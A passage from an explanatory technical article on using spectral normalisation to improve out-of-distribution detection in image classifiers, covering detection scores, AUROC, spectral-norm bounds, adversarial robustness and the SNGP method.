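# Spectral normalisation for out-of-distribution detection, on clean and on perturbed inputs

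## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what it means to constrain a network's weights

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine learning model comes from outside the distribution of the model's training data. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles should flag a photograph of a house number, since none of its labels could be right. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD). The field is still active, and Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier published a paper on *pytorch-ood*, a software library for the task, in October 2026.

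Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer of a neural network can stretch its input. It came from work on image generators, and since 2020 several groups have built it into classifiers in the hope of improving OOD detection. A detector can use a network's internal values to measure how far an input lies from the training data, but this works only if the network gives unlike images clearly different values. The constraint is meant to ensure this, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does and whether any gain survives noise or deliberate tampering.

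### Why a classifier can be confident about a house number

Most of the experiments use the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and dogs, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. SVHN contains colour photographs of digits from house numbers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and its OOD dataset is usually NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in various typefaces.

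A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The probabilities must add up to one and there is no class for "none of these", so even when the input is a house number, the classifier divides all the probability among airplanes, dogs and the other eight classes. The exponential also exaggerates the gaps between logits. For example, one logit of 8 and nine logits of 1 give the leading class a probability of 99.2%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed networks' high confidence (the probability of the leading class) on inputs that belong to none of their classes to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence was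 91%.

House numbers have a similar effect on a CIFAR-10 model. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), a standard network averaged 94.9% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The paper also proves that, in a network built with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the top probability tends to 100% as almost any image is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. As the factor increases, the scaled image eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing. With the CIFAR-10 model, a median factor of 8.1 raised confidence on random noise to 99.9%.

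The theorem shows that nothing in the standard architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. It does not fully explain the 80%, because images scaled up in this way leave the valid range of pixel values, while SVHN images stay within it.

### Detection scores

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detection score, and flags the input if the score lies on the wrong side of a threshold. The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence described above. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it despite their own warning, because OOD inputs tend to receive lower values than ID inputs even when both are high. Entropy uses all the probabilities and is defined as minus the sum of p log p over the classes. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.3, when all ten are equally probable.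 High entropy suggests an OOD input.

Both scores depend only on the softmax probabilities, so they miss any shift that affects all logits equally. Adding 4 to every logit in the earlier example, for instance, leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that keeps this information. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so the same shift moves it from −8.01 to −12.01. Lower energy means more ID-like. The paper illustrates the score with an SVHN image and a CIFAR-10 image that have similar softmax confidences, 0.99 and 1.0, but energies of −7.11 and −11.19. This example makes the method look somewhat better than it was on the whole SVHN test set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, energy accepted fewer OOD images than softmax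 confidence did (35.6% against 48.5%), but it ranked the two groups slightly worse overall.

The other two scores are computed from the features, the vector of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. To get the feature density, one fits a probability distribution, typically a Gaussian for each class, to the features of the training images and computes how probable the new image's features are under it. The features may not be Gaussian, though. *DDU*, a method that uses this score, sometimes did worse than softmax confidence on text classification with little training data, and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) suggests that the Gaussian assumption may be why.

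Gaussian-process variance comes from replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. SNGP, the method in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines an approximate version of such a layer with spectral normalisation. It passes the features through random cosine functions to obtain a vector Φ. The variance is ΦᵀΣΦ, where the matrix Σ is small in directions that the training data cover well, so an image whose features point in other directions gets a large variance. The follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), contrasts this distance from the training data with the older practice of measuring distance from the boundary between classes.

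Both feature-based scores fail under feature collapse, in which the network gives different kinds of input the same features. If a house number and a truck have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate the two.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector uses softmax confidence as its score, and three ID images score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 while two OOD images score 0.90 and 0.55. There are six ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD image at 0.55 scores lower than all three ID images, and the one at 0.90 scores lower than two of them. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%.

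AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. That area equals this probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

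Rejection rate depends on a threshold. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the share of test inputs whose highest class confidence falls below a chosen value, so that the model declines to answer. At a threshold of 0.8, the example model rejects one of the two OOD images, or 50%, but it also rejects an ID image. At 0.92 it rejects both OOD images. A high rate is good when the test set is all OOD, as theirs is. But a model that was never confident about anything would also score 100%, and the rate alone would not show that it rejects ID inputs too.

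The difficulty of the test also depends on the OOD data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as CIFAR-100 does for a CIFAR-10 model, and far-OOD inputs such as SVHN do not. The plain CIFAR-10 network in the ReLU paper detected both about equally well, with an AUROC of 85.0% on SVHN and 85.6% on CIFAR-100, although one would expect far-OOD inputs to be easier to detect. When the network was also trained to give low-confidence predictions on noise images, AUROC rose to 97.8% on SVHN and fell slightly to 85.0% on CIFAR-100.

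Even the baseline varies between laboratories. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists three earlier studies that measured softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with AUROCs of 89.9%, 90.6% and 91.8%. Including the 85.0% above, results for nominally the same method and test differ by almost seven points. Beating another study's published baseline by two points is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better, and methods are best compared within a single experiment.

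### The spectral norm, and how to cap it

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function. The spectral norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the length of a vector. This equals the matrix's largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.

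The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49, so it stretches the vector by a factor of 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), stretching it by a factor of 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of W. The larger one, 6.71, is the spectral norm, because W stretches no vector by more than that.

Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow for large matrices. Power iteration estimates the largest one more quickly. It starts with any vector of length one, multiplies it by W, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, rescales to length one, and repeats. Each round strengthens the component along the most stretched direction relative to the others, and the length of W times the current vector is the estimate. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates for the matrix above are 5.00, 6.67 and 6.7077, against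 a true value of 6.7082. They approach from below because W cannot stretch any vector by more than its largest singular value.

Power iteration converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. In a test in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), it needed up to 5,000 rounds to reach the limit of numerical precision. Training code usually performs one round per training step. One round is enough because it starts from the vector left over from the previous step, and the weights have barely changed since then.

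Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used the estimate in a penalty. They added each layer's squared spectral norm, times a small constant, to the training loss. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data similar to the training data. On CIFAR-10, with very large training batches, the penalty raised one network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 88.5%. A penalty only discourages large norms, so their final size depends on the trade-off with the rest of the loss.

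Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) took the next step in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* by fixing the norm outright. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training is prone to break down when the discriminator's output changes too sharply from one input to the next. They divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its estimated spectral norm, so that every layer had a norm of about 1. The product of the layers' norms then bounds the stretch of the whole network, provided the activation functions do not add any stretch. On ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, GANs without normalisation collapsed early in training, while theirs kept improving. When they checked the norms in a smaller network, most stayed between 1 and 1.05, though two layers were off by more than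 0.1 at first.

Classifiers generally use a looser version with a coefficient c. If a layer's estimated norm exceeds c, the method multiplies the weights by c divided by the estimate; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With c = 3, it multiplies the example matrix by 0.447, and the singular values become 3 and 1. With c = 7, the matrix stays the same. Reporting that a model "used spectral normalisation" is therefore not very informative without the value of c, because if c is large the method may never change the weights.

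The second singular value also fell, from 2.24 to 1, although it was already under the cap. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, object to this side effect and propose a clipping method that lowers only the singular values above c, which here would leave 3 and 2.24. The side effect matters for OOD detection because the concern there is that the network maps unlike inputs close together, and a cap on stretching does not by itself prevent this shrinking.

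### Why convolutions need an approximation

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is a multiplication by a very large matrix. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but its matrix on a 32-by-32 image has over four billion entries. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) points out that the same kernel defines a family of operators, so the kernel alone does not determine the matrix.

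Both Miyato papers avoid the difficulty by rearranging the kernel's weights into a small matrix, 64 by 576 in this case, and running power iteration on that. This gives the wrong norm for the convolution because the small matrix doesn't account for the overlap between neighbouring patches. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) adds each pair of neighbouring inputs. As a matrix with a single row, it has a spectral norm of 1.41, but the convolution turns a long run of ones into a run of twos, so it stretches its input by a factor of 2. Dividing the kernel by 1.41 therefore leaves a layer that still stretches by 1.41. For a 3-by-3 kernel moving one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to as many as nine patches, and the true norm can be up to three times the estimate.

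Miyato and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and padding (how the layer treats the image's edges) change the spectral norm by some fixed factor. Ignoring this factor is harmless if the goal is only steadier training, but more serious if the goal is to bound how far an output can move when the input changes.

Running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose gives a better estimate of the norm, and there is an exact formula for the case where the image wraps round at its edges. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats the warning that this formula can be badly off for other kinds of padding. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared several clipping methods on a small network, under four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride, and only their own method brought the norm to its target in all four.

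### Four ways to test a detector

The simplest test uses clean inputs, which are unmodified ID and OOD images. A second test uses corrupted inputs, where the experimenter has applied changes such as noise, blur or compression to the ID images, the OOD images or both. These changes are not chosen to fool the model.

The remaining two tests use adversarially perturbed inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to mislead the model and limited in size by a budget epsilon. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 1/255 usually means that each pixel value can change by at most one of its 256 possible levels. The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most helps the attacker, then brings the image back within the budget. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024)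 stress in *Out-of-Distribution Data* that an attack on a detector should follow the gradient of the detection score, rather than the gradient of the classification loss used in ordinary attacks.

An attacker may perturb only the OOD inputs so that they pass as familiar, which is the case Zeng and colleagues test. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the reverse case, in which the attacker perturbs ID inputs so that the detector rejects them. In the paper's example, the first attack makes a driving system mistake a mailbox for a stop sign, and the second makes it reject a real stop sign and fail to act on it.

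The five images from before show how much the choice matters. The figures below are invented, and the threshold for rejection is 0.8.

| Test condition | ID confidences | OOD confidences | AUROC | OOD rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.55 | 83% | 50% |
| OOD images blurred | 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| OOD images attacked | 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.97, 0.97 | 33% | 0% |
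| ID and OOD images attacked | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0% | 0% |

Blur happens to help in this case but could as easily have hurt, so robustness to corruption is weak evidence of robustness to attack, where the attacker searches for the most damaging change. Attacks can also push AUROC far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they reverse the order of the scores. In the ReLU paper, the plain CIFAR-10 network separated noise images from real ones with an AUROC of 82.7%, and applying PGD to the noise images reduced this to 3.5%. That attack had a budget of 0.3, about 76 times the 1/255 that Chen and colleagues used to break several standard detectors by attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

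The last two rows have the same rejection rate but very different AUROCs, because the rejection rate is measured only on OOD images and doesn't reflect how the detector treats ID images. Similarly, a detector with an AUROC of 33% when only OOD images are attacked is not necessarily better than one with 20% when both ID and OOD images are attacked. The second detector faced a harder test and might have scored above 33% if only OOD images had been attacked. Papers also use different perturbation budgets and numbers of PGD steps. A weak attack makes a detector look strong, because any particular attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, and a lower bound requires a proof.

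## What a limit on the weights implies for clean and perturbed scores

Spectral normalisation seems to offer such a proof, because if no layer can stretch its input by more than a known factor, a small perturbation can move the network's features only by a limited amount. At the settings that work well in practice, though, that limit is enormous. Researchers who build the constraint into OOD detectors usually also want a guarantee that dissimilar images keep dissimilar features, which would rule out feature collapse. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the remedy for collapse as a bound on both stretching and shrinking. Both bounds follow from a few lines of algebra, but the bound on shrinking disappears at the same practical settings.

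### How far a perturbation can move the features

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. For multiplication by a matrix, this constant is the matrix's spectral norm. For ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The Lipschitz constant of a plain feedforward network is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out. If this product is L, a perturbation of length epsilon moves the features by at most L times epsilon.

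The spectral norm concerns Euclidean length, so a limit on the change to each pixel value has to be converted to a length. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who changes each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. The features then move by at most 1.74 if L is 1, and by at most 226 if L is 130.

### Keeping unlike images apart

A cap on stretching does not guarantee the lower bound by itself, because a layer whose weights are all zero satisfies the cap. The lower bound also requires residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x), so that the block computes x + g(x).

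Take two inputs a distance d apart, and suppose that g has Lipschitz constant a. The two values of g then differ by a vector of length at most ad. The block adds this vector to the difference between the inputs, so the distance between the outputs can fall to (1 − a)d if the two vectors point in opposite directions, or rise to (1 + a)d if they point the same way. When a < 1, both limits are positive multiples of d, and the block is called bi-Lipschitz.

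The lower limit is positive only if a is below 1. If g(x) = −x, for example, then a is 1 and the block outputs zero for every input. (An appendix to a later paper by Smith and colleagues, discussed below, prints the lower factor as 1/(1 + a), but g(x) = −0.5x breaks that version, since it halves all distances and the formula promises two thirds.)

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* applies this result to a stack of blocks, where the factors multiply. Its image classifier, Wide ResNet-28-10, has 12 residual blocks with two convolutions each. The table shows the bounds for 12 blocks, ignoring batch normalisation and downsampling.

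| Lipschitz constant of each g | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |
| 9 (c = 3 on both convolutions) | no positive bound | 10¹² |
| 36 (c = 6 on both convolutions) | no positive bound | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is the setting that the SNGP paper chose for images. According to the paper, a small c pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn, and a large c can break the bi-Lipschitz property. The paper recommends trying values such as 0.9, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest one that preserves accuracy. For convolutions, this value was well above 1. The paper suggests that this is likely because the estimate of a convolution's norm is imprecise and because other components rescale the layers. Batch normalisation, for instance, divides each channel by its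 standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor, which can add stretch that c does not control.

The imprecision can be large. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) normalised the two convolutional layers of a small network to a target of 1.60, using the rearranged kernel as Miyato and colleagues had done. The layers' true norms were 7.72 and 7.45. When they ran power iteration on the convolution itself, both norms were 1.60. The error from using the rearranged kernel can exceed a factor of three when the kernel is larger than 3 by 3.

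A network with c = 6 may still preserve distances, either because its trained weights stay well below the cap or by chance. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect this.

### What a tight lower bound would buy

A tight lower bound would help against small attacks as well as on clean images. Suppose an image of a house number is at a distance of 10 from the nearest training image. An attacker with a budget of 1.74 can bring it no closer than 8.26. If the distance between any two images' features is at least 0.28 times the distance between the images, the attacked image's features will be at least 2.3 from those of any training image, whatever method the attacker uses.

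Detection needs more than this, however, because new ID images also lie some distance from the training images. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training image in feature space. To guarantee that the house number scores as more unusual than an ID test image, its smallest possible feature distance must exceed the ID image's largest possible one. With a = 0.1, the attacked house number must be about 11 times as far from the training images in pixel space as the ID image is. With a = 0.5, the ratio is 3¹², or about 531,000. Two 32-by-32 colour images can be at most 55.4 apart, so the ID image would have to lie within about 0.0001 of a training image, making it practically a copy. The theorem may therefore give no useful guarantee for detection, even when a network comfortably meets its conditions.

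### Why a loose bound settles nothing

An upper bound of 10¹² allows a perturbation of length 1.74 to move the features by more than a trillion units, so it rules out no realistic attack. It also doesn't prove that such an attack exists, because multiplying the layers' norms assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, which may be false. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their norms is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

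In real networks the gap can be enormous. Because computing the true constant is NP-hard, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute upper and lower bounds instead. Their upper bound is the usual product. For the lower bound, they measure how steeply the output changes around each of many real images and take the largest value. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. On a toy problem with two input dimensions, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389, while sampling a million points across the whole input space gave an estimate of 144.

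This suggests that the true constant is usually much nearer to the lower estimate. But they had not constrained their networks' weights, and sampling can miss steep regions that an attacker would find. When they tried adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, the lower estimate rose only slightly. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) had earlier drawn a similar distinction in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, arguing that a small Lipschitz constant may well make a network robust, but that the usual ways of computing it have theoretical and practical limits.

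### The detection score adds its own steepness

Even a good bound on the features does not bound the detection score, since the score is a further function on top. The feature density shows the problem most clearly. For a single Gaussian, the log-density of a feature vector z is

−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + constant,

where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is now their covariance matrix. Its gradient with respect to z is −Σ⁻¹(z − μ). The length of this gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the features move in the most effective direction. It grows with the distance from the mean, without limit, and it is large wherever the training features vary little.

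For example, take two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01. An image one unit from the mean along the first feature scores −0.5, leaving out the constant, and moving it 0.1 towards the mean raises this to −0.405. An image one unit away along the second feature scores −50, and the same movement raises this to −40.5, a gain a hundred times larger. For a small perturbation, the score changes by at most about L times epsilon times the length of the score's gradient with respect to the features, and spectral normalisation limits only L.

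Lowering L may not help with this score. If a network divides all its features by 10, L falls by a factor of 10. But the variances of the training features fall by a factor of 100, and the log-density of the Gaussian fitted to those features becomes 10 times steeper at the corresponding points. The log-densities of all images shift by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same and every attack works as well as before. A smaller L makes the density harder to attack only if the network shrinks the effect of perturbations more than the differences between ID and OOD images.

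The energy score can change no faster than the logits, because its gradient with respect to them is minus the vector of softmax probabilities, whose length never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an AUROC under attack requires both a small Lipschitz constant L and a limit on how fast the score changes with the logits.

### Pixel distance and meaning

The argument so far assumes that distances between images are worth preserving, but these are Euclidean distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of meaning. Adding 0.1 to every value in a photograph of a dog moves it by 5.5, more than three times the length of the attack above, yet the photograph still shows the same dog. Changing every value in one 8-by-8 patch by 0.4 also moves it by 5.5, and that may be enough to erase the dog's face. A network that preserved pixel distances would treat the two changes as equally important.

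The SNGP paper anticipates the objection and argues that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve a "semantically meaningful distance" instead of a pixel distance. On this account, the upper bound keeps the features from changing too much when the pixels change in meaningless ways, and the lower bound keeps them from changing too little when the pixels change in meaningful ones.

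The reply plausibly describes what training might do, but it does not follow from the theorem. The spectral norm is based on Euclidean length, so the bounds apply equally to every change of a given length. The lower bound keeps the network sensitive to a change in brightness just as it does to a change of animal. If the features come to reflect meaning, it is because training on labels makes them more sensitive to some directions than to others within the limits. The looser the limits, the more this depends on training.

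### Downsampling breaks the argument

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, found a more basic problem. The theorem about residual blocks assumes that a block's output has as many dimensions as its input, but image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions. Wide ResNet-28-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. The paper proves that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever the spectral norms of its layers. For example, a layer that averages two pixels maps both (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) to 0.5. For the Wide ResNet, there are at least 2,432 independent directions around any image in which a very small step leaves the features practically unchanged.

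The SNGP paper noted that networks can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. The two claims are compatible if natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, because a map can preserve distances on that part and lose them elsewhere. This gives some reassurance about clean inputs but little about perturbed ones, because an attacker isn't limited to natural images.

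Smith and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee to explain why the method still seems to work. The usual downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels, for example every second row and column. Discarding pixels destroys fine detail but keeps coarse structure. Black and white stripes one pixel wide become a uniform patch, while a gradual change from light to dark survives. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block preserves at least a fixed fraction of the coarse difference between two images if g has a constant below 1 and the difference between the inputs to each ReLU is mainly coarse.

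They then checked the condition and the conclusion on small Wide ResNets, training 25 for each setting on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The condition held for 86% of the inputs, but for only 18% to 54% at later stages of the network. The conclusion held more often than this would suggest. With coefficients of 0.9 to 0.99, they found no violations at any of four stages. With larger coefficients, it held at the worst stage in 98% of cases for c = 3, 92% for c = 6 and 85% for c = 9.

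Without spectral normalisation, the share was 86% at the worst stage and 100% at the other three. So on familiar images, ordinary training alone produced most of the property, and a coefficient of 9 made no clear difference. The networks with coefficients above 1 often violated the conclusion early in training but mostly satisfied it later, which the paper cannot explain. The test did not measure OOD detection, so it does not show whether the remaining difference matters there.

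The same paper also searched for collapse deliberately. The search starts from an image and takes many small random steps, removing from each step the component that would change the features most, so the image drifts far while its features barely move. The search succeeded on standard networks, even when restricted to coarse changes. Adding filters after every block to remove fine detail made the features respond to coarse changes, but accuracy dropped considerably, and fine changes still left the features almost unchanged.

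This differs from the attacks described earlier, which must keep the perturbation small. It does disprove the general claim that distant images have distant features, and counterexamples are easy to find by searching. A test set of natural images would contain few of them, so good results on clean data are little evidence that they don't exist.

Later work has often assumed the lower bound instead of enforcing it. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies spectral normalisation to a small output module attached to a vision transformer, a type of image model. It acknowledges that this enforces only the upper bound, and only on the module. It relies on the transformer's earlier training to prevent collapse. The SNGP paper took a similar approach with the language model BERT. It constrained only one layer near the output because, it reports, the pre-trained model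 already preserved distances well.

### What the constraint does for labels under attack

There is better evidence that spectral normalisation protects a classifier's labels. Farnia and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs so it learns to resist them. They used three perturbation methods: a single gradient step, an iterated version equivalent to PGD with 15 steps, and a method that penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. On CIFAR-10 with a version of the AlexNet classifier, adding spectral normalisation raised test accuracy under attack by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.04 respectively. Under PGD, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 62%.

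The first two attacks had a Euclidean budget of 2.44, which the researchers set at 5% of the average input length, so that average was about 49. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the maximum length would be 55.4, for an entirely white image. The researchers therefore probably scaled the images differently, and the budget is not directly comparable with the 1.74 above.

Spectral normalisation without adversarial training also made the network more robust, but less so than adversarial training alone. The improvement seems to come largely from reduced overfitting. Under PGD training, adding spectral normalisation lowered accuracy on attacked training images from 99% to 92% but raised it on attacked test images. Other ways of reducing overfitting also helped, but less. Accuracy on attacked validation images was 48% without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55%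 with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation reached only 55% when it was applied to the rearranged kernel instead of the true convolution.

Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, report larger gains on German traffic signs, although they penalise the spectral norm, as Yoshida and Miyato do, rather than capping it. Four attacks reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier to between 40% and 78% without a penalty, and to between 87% and 93% with theirs. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 83.5% to 95.5%, so part of the gain under attack reflects a better classifier.

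### Why robust labels do not make robust OOD scores

A prediction stays correct under attack as long as the correct class keeps the highest logit. An OOD score has to keep its position relative to the scores of other images, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change the gap between any two logits by more than 3. Suppose also that a dog image's "dog" logit exceeds each of the other nine by 6, while a house-number image's top logit exceeds the others by only 1.

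| Image | Gap before attack | Confidence before | Gap after attack | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 6 | 98% | 3 | 69% |
| House number (OOD) | 1 | 23% | 4 | 86% |

The limit on the logits keeps the dog's gap at 3 or more, so the attacker cannot change its label. The detector can still fail, because the same limit allows him to raise the house number's score above a rejection threshold of 80%, and to reverse the order of the two images' scores if he perturbs both.

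Adversarial training perturbs training images and trains the network to keep their labels, so it does not directly constrain the network's response to an image of a house number. A robust classifier may even ignore the details that would have distinguished the house number from the training images. A detector can also be perfectly stable but useless. For example, a network that gives every image the same features has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an AUROC of 50%.

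*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) gives some evidence that the two properties do not always occur together in practice. It tested adversarially trained models, as well as an ordinary network with spectral normalisation and a residual connection added. One of its detection scores, computed from the features without using labels, depended on how good the features were on clean images, not on how smooth or robust the network was. Spectral normalisation and the residual connection together improved other scores computed from the same features, so whether they help depends partly on the score. All of these scores were for unperturbed OOD images. When Zeng and colleagues perturbed the OOD images themselves, SNGP's ability to reject them collapsed, even though SNGP uses spectral normalisation.

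## SNGP: spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output

Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and extended it in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). They wanted a single network to estimate its uncertainty as well as a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random initial weights.

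In both papers, SNGP detected OOD images better than an ordinary network, but it is less clear how much spectral normalisation contributed. In the 2020 results, it was essential for the CIFAR-100 model, but in the 2022 results, nearly all of the gain came from the Gaussian process.

### Distance awareness

The papers call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty reflects how far an input is from the training data. They argue that good uncertainty estimates require this property, and they treat prediction as a game in which the model assigns probabilities to the K classes and an opponent, nature, chooses the true label. On ID inputs, nature must follow the distribution that produced the training data, but on OOD inputs it can choose whichever label gives the model the largest loss. A minimax strategy minimises the model's worst-case loss.

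One suitable loss is the Brier score. It compares each class's predicted probability with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. Suppose a ten-class model gives "truck" 91% and every other class 1%. If nature chooses "dog", the loss is 0.91² + 0.99² + 8 × 0.01², or 1.81. Giving every class 10% costs 0.90 whatever nature chooses, and no other prediction has a smaller worst case. The best strategy is therefore to trust the trained classifier on ID inputs and to predict all classes equally on OOD inputs:

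p(y | x) = P(ID) × p_ID(y | x) + P(OOD) × 1/K

Here P(ID) is the true probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and p_ID is the classifier's ordinary prediction.

This result rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that P(ID) is known, although estimating it is the central problem in OOD detection. It assumes that every OOD input has a true label among the K classes, but a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 model has no such label. It also assumes the worst case for that label. The 2022 paper notes in a footnote that this is conservative when an OOD class is related to a training class. For example, if a CIFAR-10 model is given a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, it is sensible for the model to favour "truck".

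The step from the formula to distance is even less rigorous. According to the papers, a model needs a good notion of distance to estimate P(ID), but the proof does not rule out other ways of estimating it. The formal definition also uses the average distance to all the training data, which has an odd consequence. Suppose the data form two equal, tight clusters on a line, at −5 and 5. The average squared distance to the data is 25 from the empty point at 0, but 50 from a point in either cluster. The 2020 definition squares the distance, so a model that satisfies it should be more certain at 0 than on its own training data. The 2022 definition does not square the distance, and the two points tie. A Gaussian process avoids this problem because its variance depends mainly on nearby training points, which is presumably the intended behaviour.

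### The method, step by step

A distance-aware classifier needs hidden layers that keep dissimilar images apart and an output layer that responds to distance between features. SNGP uses spectral normalisation for the hidden layers and a Gaussian process for the output.

For the hidden layers of the Wide ResNet, c was 6, which is too loose for the theorem about residual blocks to guarantee anything. In the 2022 paper, the researchers chose c by how well the model predicted labels on validation data. They used 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 0.95 for the language model BERT, and 10 for a network that classifies bacterial DNA. Because they did not tune c on OOD data, the comparison with other methods is fair, but the model might have detected OOD images better with another value.

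The features h then go to the Gaussian-process output layer, which uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity, to compare inputs. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which equals 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of images.

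Random Fourier features avoid this cost. The method multiplies h by a fixed matrix of random numbers, adds a fixed random shift to each result, and takes the cosine:

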